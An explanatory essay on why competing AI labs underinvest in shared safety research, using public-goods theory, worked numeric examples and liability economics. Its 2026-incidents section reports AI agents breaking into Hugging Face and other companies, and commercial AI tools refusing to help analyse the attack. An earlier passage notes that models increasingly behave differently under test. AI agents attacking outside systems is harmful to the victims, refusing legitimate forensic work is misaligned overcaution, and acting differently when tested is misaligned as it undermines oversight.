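# Why competing AI developers underinvest in shared safety research

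## What shared safety research is and who benefits from it

Shared safety research produces results that competing developers can all use to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Developers get these results when someone publishes them, when several companies fund the work jointly, or when the knowledge leaks out, for instance as researchers change employers. Part of the funding comes from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

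An AI lab that pays for a safety finding bears the whole cost, but its rivals may be able to use the finding for free, and much of the benefit may go to people who have no dealings with any lab. Economic theory predicts that companies in this position will spend too little on the research. Economists analyzed this problem for basic science in the 1950s, and their terms apply to AI with few changes.

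### Three things a lab can spend on

A lab can spend its next million dollars on making its models more capable, for example through bigger training runs or better ways of refining a model after its initial training.

A developer can instead put the money into safeguards it already knows how to build. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding a filter to a product takes skill and money, but the engineers know roughly what result to expect.

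Safety research deals with problems that have no dependable solution yet. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, describes the aim of this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides the work into methods for assessing risk, building systems that meet a specification, and monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

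The line between safety research and capability work is hard to draw. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford and partner institutions, describes a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that makes a model easier to oversee can also make it more powerful. The report treats shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and tools that detect harmful content as separable from capability work. It treats alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and reliability improvements as closely tied to capability work. Testing falls into both categories, since some tests need a sophisticated AI system to run them. Safety research that also improves the product repays part of its cost, so a lab has more reason to fund it but may not want to share it with rivals. The overlap also allows what the report calls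 safety-washing, the use of safety language to describe advances in capability.

### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists now usually define a public good as something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. The first condition comes from a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, which began the modern theory of public goods, and Richard Musgrave proposed the second a few years later. National defence is the textbook case. In AI, a published auditing method comes close, because a second lab can run it without getting in the way of the first, and the first can't prevent the second from using it.

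An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it, and that nobody pays for. If a criminal uses a lab's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed by a release decision it had no part in. Public goods always create externalities, but not every externality comes from a public good. The encyclopedia gives the example of a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Similarly, a filter that stops the attack benefits the hospital, which pays nothing for it, but the filter may be useless to any other lab.

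When others benefit from a firm's research without paying for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. For example, a lab receives a spillover when it tests its models with a rival's published method. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can capture. Suppose a lab finds a training technique that makes its model more dependable, and business customers pay extra for that dependability. The lab captures some of the value until its competitors can match it, and much less after that.

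Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is therefore better off not paying, whether the other pays (100 instead of 25) or not (zero instead of a loss of 50). So neither pays, and they go without a station they both wanted. But someone who valued the station at 200 would buy it alone, a case the economist Mancur Olson discussed in 1965. A lab free-rides when it trims its own auditing team because it expects a competitor to publish something good next year.

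### Which safety work rivals can use

Few things exactly fit the strict definition of a public good, which the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls "highly restrictive". Safety work varies widely in how closely it fits.

| Kind of work | Use to rival labs | Can the lab keep rivals out? | Who gains outside the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published auditing method | High, if they have the staff and computing power to run it | No | People affected by the models of any lab that adopts it |
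| Unpublished training recipe for safer behaviour | High, if they learned of it | Yes, while it stays secret | People affected by that lab's models |
| Safeguard tuned to one product | Low, since they would have to rebuild it for their own | Yes, though there is little to withhold | People affected by that product |

The unpublished recipe is what economists call a club good. Like a film in a cinema, it can serve one more person without leaving less for the others, but its owner can keep people out. How well the owner can do this depends on law and technology, and it can change. For example, anyone with a receiver could once tune in to a radio broadcast, but digital broadcasters can now shut out people who have not paid. A lab keeps others out mostly through secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues expect that secrecy to fail in time, because advances in robustness or in interpretability (the study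 of what goes on inside a model) have tended to influence the whole field, where researchers have customarily published their papers and code. But a lab can abandon that custom, and how long a finding would stay inside one company depends on the project.

A published safety method is limited as a public good because rivals need computing power and specialised researchers to apply it, and a researcher who spends the year at one lab is not available to another. Blomquist and colleagues therefore treat the inputs to safety work as private goods, even where the resulting knowledge is public.

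The last column of the table differs from the others because a lab can hide a recipe from its competitors, but it cannot limit the benefit of preventing a disaster to its own customers. Even safety work that a lab keeps entirely private can therefore have large external benefits, which a lab that considers only its profits has no reason to count.

### From basic science to AI safety

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson asked why private companies spend less on basic research than society would want. His paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", compares the value of research to society with its value to whoever pays for it. A company funds a project when it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. If it could capture the project's full value, its choice would match society's. Companies can sometimes capture nearly all the value of applied research with a clear goal, but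 they seldom can with basic research, because its results serve mainly as inputs to other research, often in fields where they don't operate.

Nelson used Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera as an example of a discovery whose value nobody could have estimated in advance. Pasteur accidentally gave some birds a weak culture, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he redirected his research to find out why. Nelson expected companies with a broad range of products to fund more basic research, because they have a better chance of using whatever it turns up. He expected companies under strong competition to avoid work that would not soon lead to a patent, because they could profit from it only by keeping it secret. Frontier labs fit both descriptions, because their general-purpose models give them many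 uses for a discovery and they have close rivals.

AI companies pay for safety research and publish some of it, but this does not by itself show that there is enough of it. Nelson's argument about basic research explains why. Suppose companies fund basic research until another dollar spent would bring them just a dollar back. That dollar would also benefit other people, so the fact that companies do any basic research is a sign that society should pay for more. This inference requires publicly funded research to be just as good as company research and no more expensive at the margin. Nelson conceded that the two are not really the same commodity, so he had no conclusive proof.

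Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of his earlier paper but changed his mind on two points. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic science, but by then companies held patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also come to think it misleading to explain universities and public laboratories only as a response to market failure, since they have traditions and purposes of their own. The second point matters for AI because universities, charities and government institutes also do safety research, so a shortfall in AI companies' spending does not necessarily mean an equal shortfall in the total.

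Blomquist and colleagues compare four international documents from 2024 that apply the term "public good" to AI safety but differ on what the good is. The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety applies the term to safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, put forward by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the social scientist Alondra Nelson and others, applies it to scientific understanding of AI. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese working report, applies it to the capacity to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body includes technical safety, knowledge, institutions and infrastructure. Someone who agrees that AI safety is a public good may therefore not be making any specific claim about research.

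Blomquist and colleagues argue, much as Nelson did, that each company has reason to wait for the others because it pays for safety work whose benefits spread to others. They also see drawbacks in the label. Talk of a common responsibility may take pressure off the few developers best placed to act. And if everyone expects companies to pay for research and give away the findings, companies may do less of it.

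### Too little research, or too little sharing

The world can end up short of safety knowledge in two ways. A lab may decide against a study because others would get most of the benefit. Or it may do the study but keep the result to itself, so rival labs work without it even though sharing it would cost almost nothing.

Reducing one of these failures can worsen the other. The San Francisco Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, explains this in terms of price. Once someone has paid to produce knowledge, society generally gains most if others can have it for almost nothing, because supplying one more user costs almost nothing. But private researchers who charged that price would never recover what they had spent. So secrecy and patents give a lab more reason to do research but let fewer people use the results, while a duty to publish spreads existing findings but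 may discourage the next study. An official who sees a shortage of published safety work needs to know whether labs have finished results they haven't published, because otherwise a publication rule will have nothing to release.

The number of labs that must act also differs. Some technical problems need solving only once, and one well-funded team can be enough to do it. Blomquist and colleagues give advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a possible example. But protection against a dangerous system may be only as good as the practice of the least careful developer, so every lab has to adopt what that team discovers.

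Labs have little reason to hide findings that give them hardly any competitive edge. Song and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Their examples include risk thresholds and some verification methods, and they argue that an AI incident damages everyone, whichever organisation caused it. This is a good reason to expect labs to share such findings, but a weaker reason to expect them to fund the research, because a lab willing to give a finding away may still prefer that somebody else pay for it.

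### An illustrative case

In an invented example, four frontier labs compete, and researchers could develop a method for detecting hidden aims in a model, meaning goals that its developers did not intend and that do not show in its ordinary behaviour. Such a method would be useful because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it was.

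In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the method is worth $50 million to Lab A, $20 million to Lab B, and $15 million each to Labs C and D. Each lab's figure is the profit it would gain from finding such problems in its own models before they caused trouble. The method is worth another $900 million to everyone else, including customers and people who have never used an AI product.

All five figures apply only if all four labs have the method and use it. A lab that kept the method to itself might also earn an exclusivity profit from being the only one able to offer models checked this way. The public would then get less than 900 million, because the other three labs would keep releasing models without the check.

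## How to calculate the shortfall in spending

To claim that labs underinvest in safety research is to compare their spending with some better amount, so the claim is meaningless until that amount is specified. Two obvious benchmarks are available. The joint-profit benchmark is the spending that would maximise the labs' combined profits, as if they had a single owner. The social benchmark is the spending that would maximise benefits to everyone, including people outside the industry. Labs that each consider only their own profit when setting a budget will usually spend less than either benchmark. A lab executive who wants the industry to pool more money probably has the joint-profit benchmark in mind, while a regulator worried about biological weapons probably has the social one. They can agree that spending is too low and still disagree by a factor of ten about the right amount.

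### Samuelson's condition

Both benchmarks follow from a rule in Samuelson's 1954 paper. An efficient economy produces a public good until the value of the last unit, summed over everyone who benefits, equals the cost of that unit. The rule sums these values because many people can benefit from the same research finding. Only one person eats a given loaf of bread, so an efficient economy bakes until the last loaf is worth its cost to that person.

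The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derive the condition for two people. They make the first person as well off as possible while holding the second at a fixed level of utility and staying within what the economy can produce. At the best point,

U¹_G / U¹_x + U²_G / U²_x = F_G / F_x

Each term on the left is the amount of private consumption (x) that one person would give up for a little more of the public good (G). The term on the right is the amount that the economy must give up to produce that extra amount of G.

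With research measured in dollars, the rule becomes simpler. Let Bᵢ(G) be the benefit to party i when total spending is G. Society's net gain is the sum of all the benefits minus G, and it peaks where

B₁′(G) + B₂′(G) + … + Bₙ′(G) = 1

Here Bᵢ′(G) is the value to party i of one more dollar of research. A lab that chooses alone stops spending where its own Bᵢ′(G) equals 1, because it pays all of the last dollar but counts only its own benefit. For the joint-profit benchmark, the sum includes only the labs.

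Bergstrom (1993) says in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the rule holds only if the taxes that pay for the public good do not distort the economy. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy more than a dollar, for example by discouraging work, the efficient amount of publicly funded research will generally be smaller.

### The illustrative case in numbers

To calculate the shortfall in the invented example of Labs A to D, suppose the labs can spend any amount on research into hidden aims. Each party's benefit has a scale, b, taken from the earlier figures: 50 for Lab A, 20 for Lab B, 15 each for Labs C and D, and 900 for everyone else. When total spending is G million dollars, a party with scale b gains b × ln G million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives diminishing returns because each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, about $35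 million for Lab A, but costs twice as much as the doubling before it.

With this formula, the next dollar of research is worth b/G to each party. Lab A keeps spending until 50/G equals 1, which happens when total spending reaches $50 million. At that total, the next dollar would be worth only 40 cents to Lab B and 30 cents each to Labs C and D, so they spend nothing. The next dollar is worth 100/G to the four labs together, so the joint-profit benchmark is $100 million. It is worth 1,000/G when everyone else is included, so the social benchmark is $1,000 million.

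The result that one lab pays for everything doesn't depend on the logarithm. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian found that when a computer system's reliability depends on the total effort of several parties, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. This need not be the party that could do the work most cheaply. If Lab B could do the research at half of Lab A's cost, its ratio would be 40 against Lab A's 50, and Lab A would still pay for all of it.

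### How much of the gap comes from free-riding

In this illustration, spending falls $950 million short of the social benchmark. Free-riding among the labs accounts for $50 million of the shortfall, because they spend $50 million instead of the $100 million they would spend without free-riding. The other $900 million arises because no lab earns anything from preventing harm outside the industry. An agreement that completely ended free-riding would double spending but leave about 95% of the shortfall.

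Under the logarithmic formula, the labs' total spending when they choose separately equals the largest b among them. The joint-profit benchmark equals the sum of the labs' b's, and the social benchmark equals the sum of everyone's b's. The same three totals give the split of the shortfall for other invented numbers. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Illustrative case | Labs separately | Labs jointly | Society | Gap from free-riding | Gap from outside harm |
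|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 900 |
| Ten equal labs (b = 10 each) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| One dominant lab (b = 90, others 10 in total) | 90 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Running example, outside benefit of 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Running example, no outside benefit | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The number of labs and their relative size affect the part of the shortfall caused by free-riding, but the benefit to people outside the labs matters far more when it is large. Free-riding could explain the whole shortfall in research that mostly helps labs avoid embarrassing product failures, but it is likely to explain only a small part of the shortfall in research that might prevent an epidemic.

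Early increases in spending do more good per dollar than later ones. In the running example, raising total spending from $50 million to $1,000 million would bring society a net gain of about $2,046 million. The first $50 million of that increase brings about $643 million, nearly a third of the gain for about a twentieth of the money. Society gets this gain only if total spending rises. If an outside funder put up $50 million, Lab A would have no reason to keep paying, and the total would stay at $50 million.

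The social benchmark is also sensitive to how fast returns diminish, which nobody knows for safety research. Under the logarithm, doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar. If doubling instead cut that value to a quarter, and Lab A still stopped at $50 million, the joint-profit benchmark would fall from $100 million to about $71 million. The social benchmark would fall from $1,000 million to about $224 million, even though the last dollar Lab A spends would be worth as much to society as before.

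All of this applies to research, where one team's work adds to another's. But when safety is only as good as the least careful developer's safeguards, which Varian calls the weakest-link case, identical developers can reach the level that is best for the group without any agreement, because each gains by matching the others. They can also get stuck at a lower level, because none of them benefits from being more careful than the rest. Either way, they don't account for harm to outsiders.

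### Estimates from company research in general

Economists have tried to measure this kind of gap for company research as a whole. This is difficult because a firm's research affects other firms in two opposite ways, by giving them ideas and by taking their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how much US firms overlapped in the technologies they patented and in the industries they sold in. Two firms can overlap in technology but not in markets, as when a chipmaker and a maker of medical scanners patent similar inventions but never compete for a customer. A firm's value should rise with research by firms that use similar technology and fall with research by its competitors.

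Firms in the same field may all do more research because the field is promising, which would look like a spillover. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to any one firm's prospects. They found that spillovers outweighed the business taken from rivals, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms generated lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches. Frontier labs build on closely related techniques, so this finding gives some reason to expect larger spillovers among them.

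*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, a 2018 working paper by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, extended the data to 2015 and covered nearly three times as many firms. It estimated the return on an extra dollar of research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm. The ratio between the two had grown from about 3 to about 4. The results call for caution because in one check, which relied on the tax changes, the link between a firm's market value and its technological neighbours' research shrank by two-thirds, although the effect on productivity held up.

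How much more labs should spend on safety research depends on how quickly its returns diminish. If the last dollar is worth four times as much to society as to the firm, the logarithmic formula implies a fourfold increase in spending, but the more steeply diminishing returns considered above imply only a doubling. The ratio of 4 is also estimated from firms that patent, while much safety research is never patented. And since the estimates are based on firms' sales, productivity and market value, they leave out the benefit of preventing a disaster. The ratio is therefore likely to be too low for research aimed at catastrophes.

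### Can labs spend too much?

Firms that compete for the same prize can overspend on research, because part of the winner's gain comes from the losers. Suppose Lab D spends $10 million on a private method for checking its models and earns $15 million from customers who leave Lab C. Lab D gains $5 million, but Lab C loses $15 million, so the two labs together are $10 million worse off. If this were typical, labs would be spending more than the joint-profit benchmark.

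Lucking and colleagues accept that strong enough rivalry could overturn the usual conclusion that firms underinvest. Rivalry was weaker than the spillovers in their data, but that is an average over many industries, and a few labs selling similar models may compete more fiercely than most firms. They also found that when competitors' research was 10% higher, a firm's own research spending relative to its sales was 5.4% higher, as one would expect if firms try to keep up with rivals.

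A lab may spend more on safety than is best for the industry but still less than is best for society. If Lab D's method also prevents $30 million of harm to outsiders, society gains $20 million overall, even though the project lowers the industry's combined profit. The objection is therefore strongest for safety work that wins customers but does little for anyone else.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, similarly argues that competition can lead to too much or too little safety research, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. He expects labs to work hard on frequent failures such as hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact), because the lab that solves them gains an advantage. He expects labs to neglect rare catastrophes, because the commercial payoff from work on them is doubtful and slow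 to arrive. As evidence, he cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey shows that these experts think safety research gets too little priority, but not how large the spending shortfall is.

### What society should spend to avoid an AI catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to calculate directly how much society should spend. He starts with the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim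 that this response was optimal.

In his model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. They should spend until the last dollar's worth of consumption they give up equals the value of the risk it removes. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income they spend on lowering the risk, η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. With the cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and s is slightly less.

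The full model adds diminishing returns. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time changes this figure considerably.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
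|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the main assumptions at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, about $850 per American per year, in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount is zero if the risk is 0.1% and every other assumption stays at its baseline.

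These figures count only people alive today, except where the table includes a future generation. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the far future.

The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumes because there is little evidence to estimate it from. He says he can't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026). His total also covers everything that reduces the risk, not just research, so subtracting labs' research budgets from it would not give the shortfall in research. The total does suggest that the benefit to people outside the lab could be very large if the risk is anywhere near 1%. A lab would weigh that risk differently from Jones's representative citizen, because most of the people who might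 die are not its owners and limited liability caps what its owners can lose.

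## How much of a catastrophe's cost a lab would bear

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but people the company harms generally cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. An accident can therefore cost a lab's owners no more than the lab is worth, however much it costs everyone else.

### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company that cannot pay the damages a court awards is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they have to lose. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend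 too little on running it safely. A lab makes similar choices when it decides whether to release a model and how much to spend on safety.

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careful. If its assets y are smaller than h, and it aims only to maximise its expected profit, it minimises x + p(x) × y instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and if y is small enough it spends nothing.

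Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that does $20 trillion of harm, equivalent to two million deaths at the official value of about $10 million a life. The lab can lose at most its own value, which is 5% of the harm. A research programme that cuts the probability of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points is therefore worth at most $100 million to the lab, but $2 billion to society. If the programme costs $500 million, society would gain a net $1.5 billion, but the lab would lose at least $400 million, so it does not fund the programme.

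The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 0.1% without the programme, and a court would count the programme as sufficient care. The lab then has good reason to spend $500 million on the programme, because doing so removes an expected liability of $1 billion. But this works only if the court knows what the lab should have done. A court can fairly easily fault a lab for leaving out a safeguard that its competitors use, but much less easily for failing to discover one that nobody has. A negligence rule therefore probably encourages labs to adopt known precautions more than it encourages research.

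Trout points to studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. He also describes an opposing effect, identified by the economist T. Randolph Beard in 1990. If a company goes bankrupt, its victims get whatever it has left, so any money it spent on care beforehand leaves less for them. This makes care cheaper for the company. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. At a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, it is a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on care.

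Whether a lab is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked which AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that many startups could not. He thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money. His assessment of Anthropic is now out of date because the company has grown so much. It filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, at an expected value of more than $1 trillion according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has $131 billion on hand.

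The limit on what labs can pay therefore matters mainly for very large disasters. Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and insurance on that scale does not exist. Even a lab that could pay hundreds of billions could not pay $20 trillion. Victims also would not receive the lab's full market value, because much of that value is expected profit that would be lost if the business collapsed.

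Trout concludes that other problems distort labs' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is not evidence, and it concerns sums that the largest labs could probably raise. But Shavell's model leaves out things that the head of a lab may care about, such as future profits and goals other than money.

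### Harm that a lab never has to pay for

A rich lab can also escape paying if nobody holds it responsible. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", who avoids being caught. Earlier writers often treated them as the same. Requiring a lab to hold more money would help only with the first problem.

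If q is the chance that victims make the lab pay, the lab's expected payment after an accident is q times the harm or q times the lab's assets, whichever is smaller. The table applies this formula to the illustrative lab worth $1 trillion, assuming that damages are the lab's only cost from an accident.

| Harm | Chance that the lab has to pay | Value to the lab of cutting the risk by 0.01 points | Value to society | Lab's share |
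|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | 10% | $0.1 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $20 trillion | 100% | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| $20 trillion | 10% | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |

Some harm is hard to trace to a particular lab. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that result from several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) interacting, because it would be hard to prove which of them caused the damage. Other harm is too small for each person to sue over. If an AI system costs 100 million people $100 each, the total is $10 billion, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $100. A class action can combine such claims, though someone still has to organise it and prove what caused the harm.

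Delay also reduces the lab's share of the cost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 billion payment due in ten years is worth about $390 million today. By then, evidence may have disappeared and the executives who made the decision may have left.

No payment would be enough for some losses. A court can award money to the relatives of someone who dies, but it cannot compensate the person who died. If a disaster killed entire families, there might be no relatives left to bring a claim, and there would be no courts after human extinction.

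### Who paid for the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* describes how Hugging Face had to investigate the attack itself. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents.

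Hugging Face asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which researchers could use to develop better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million was meant as a contribution to the whole field, not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told CNN that talks with OpenAI were going well. He also said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026).

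Some victims may not know whom to ask for compensation. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software package registry RubyGems to pause signups. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating.

The law on such cases is unsettled. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in August. By then, Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. Dickinson Wright describes one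 large provider's new contract terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift losses to customers, but they do not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to them.

The victims bore the first costs, some of which OpenAI may still have to repay. OpenAI could afford to, since investors had already valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. But the victims faced other obstacles, including unsettled law, the cost of suing and, for RubyGems, the difficulty of finding out who was responsible. These obstacles correspond to the rows of the table where the lab could pay but probably won't have to.

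The incidents are weaker evidence that a lack of research caused the harm. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed the Hugging Face breach on human error, possibly OpenAI's failure to isolate a test environment properly. If they are right, OpenAI could have prevented the breach with known precautions.

### Would labs be careful because they would die too?

One objection is that a large enough catastrophe would also destroy the lab that caused it. If it killed everyone, the lab's owners and employees would die too. The heads of frontier labs are often rich already, so they have far more to lose from an early death than to gain from another billion dollars. On this view, well-informed leaders would avoid a serious risk of extinction out of self-interest. The objection implies that leaders who take such a risk do so because they don't understand what AI will do, and that a tax on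 AI development would be the wrong remedy.

This is a good argument that labs are not indifferent to extinction, but it doesn't show that they will spend enough to prevent it. Suppose the $500 million research programme reduces the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The lab's value is still $1 trillion, so the programme is worth $100 million to the owners financially. If 10,000 owners and employees each value their own life at $10 million, the lower risk of death adds another $10 million. The total of $110 million is less than the programme costs, so the lab still doesn't fund it. At the same value per life, the programme would be worth about $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States alone.

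The official value of a life may greatly understate how much people as rich as the heads of labs value their own lives, especially when the risk is large. Lab heads may also care deeply about their families and about humanity. Both factors would bring a lab's choices closer to those the public would make. The size of the effect depends on how likely the lab's leaders think a catastrophe is, how heavily they discount the future, and whether they think their own caution would prevent a catastrophe.

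People who think AI is dangerous are less likely to start an AI company than people who think it is safe, so the industry may end up being run by those who most underestimate the risk. Trout sees overconfidence and this "winner's curse" as serious problems in a young industry full of startups. If a lab's leaders sincerely put the benefit of the research programme at a tenth of its true size, it is worth a tenth as much to them. But low estimates cannot explain every lab's behaviour. Trout notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and Anthropic has continued to build more capable models.

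Discounting affects this objection less, because the public also cares less about distant risks. It widens the gap only if labs are more impatient than the public, which is plausible for startups. Their investors expect rapid revenue growth, as Trout points out, and founders can sell shares long before a disaster.

Even a lab leader who fears a catastrophe may carry on if she believes a rival would cause it anyway. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if her lab continues and 9% if it stops. By stopping, she would lose the whole business and remove only a tenth of the danger to her life. If she also thinks her lab is more careful than its replacement would be, she may conclude that stopping would increase the danger. Anthropic said in its filing that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own approach might not fully mitigate,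 according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also told investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

This belief explains why labs keep building AI, but it explains less well why they would neglect shared safety research. People at a lab who expect a competitor's model to kill them have a strong reason to want competitors to have good safety methods. They also have a commercial reason, because a serious accident at any frontier lab could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. Anthropic warned investors of this, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even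 so, free-riding remains a problem. Shared safety research is also needed if a lab acts out of ignorance, because it would produce the knowledge the lab lacks.

The case that labs will neglect safety is stronger for disasters that kill many outsiders but leave the lab's leaders alive. Suppose criminals use a model to help create an epidemic that kills 200,000 people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $2 trillion, twice the value of the illustrative lab. Its owners could lose their shares, but they may lose much less if nobody can prove that the epidemic would not have happened without the model. The leaders would probably survive, like most other people. Limited liability and the difficulty of tracing harm are enough reason to expect the lab to take too little care here, even if its leaders are patient and estimate the risk correctly. Predicting that they would knowingly run a large risk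 of extinction requires a further assumption, such as that they are impatient or believe rivals would go ahead regardless.

A lab still ignores more total harm from extinction than from a smaller catastrophe, because almost everyone who would die is an outsider. Some research reduces both dangers. A lab that fears losing control of its models may fund ways to monitor AI agents, which could also stop agents from breaking into a hospital's computers. But fear for their own lives gives the lab's leaders less reason to fund research on keeping criminals from using a model to make a weapon that would kill thousands of strangers.

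## How the race to be first takes resources from safety

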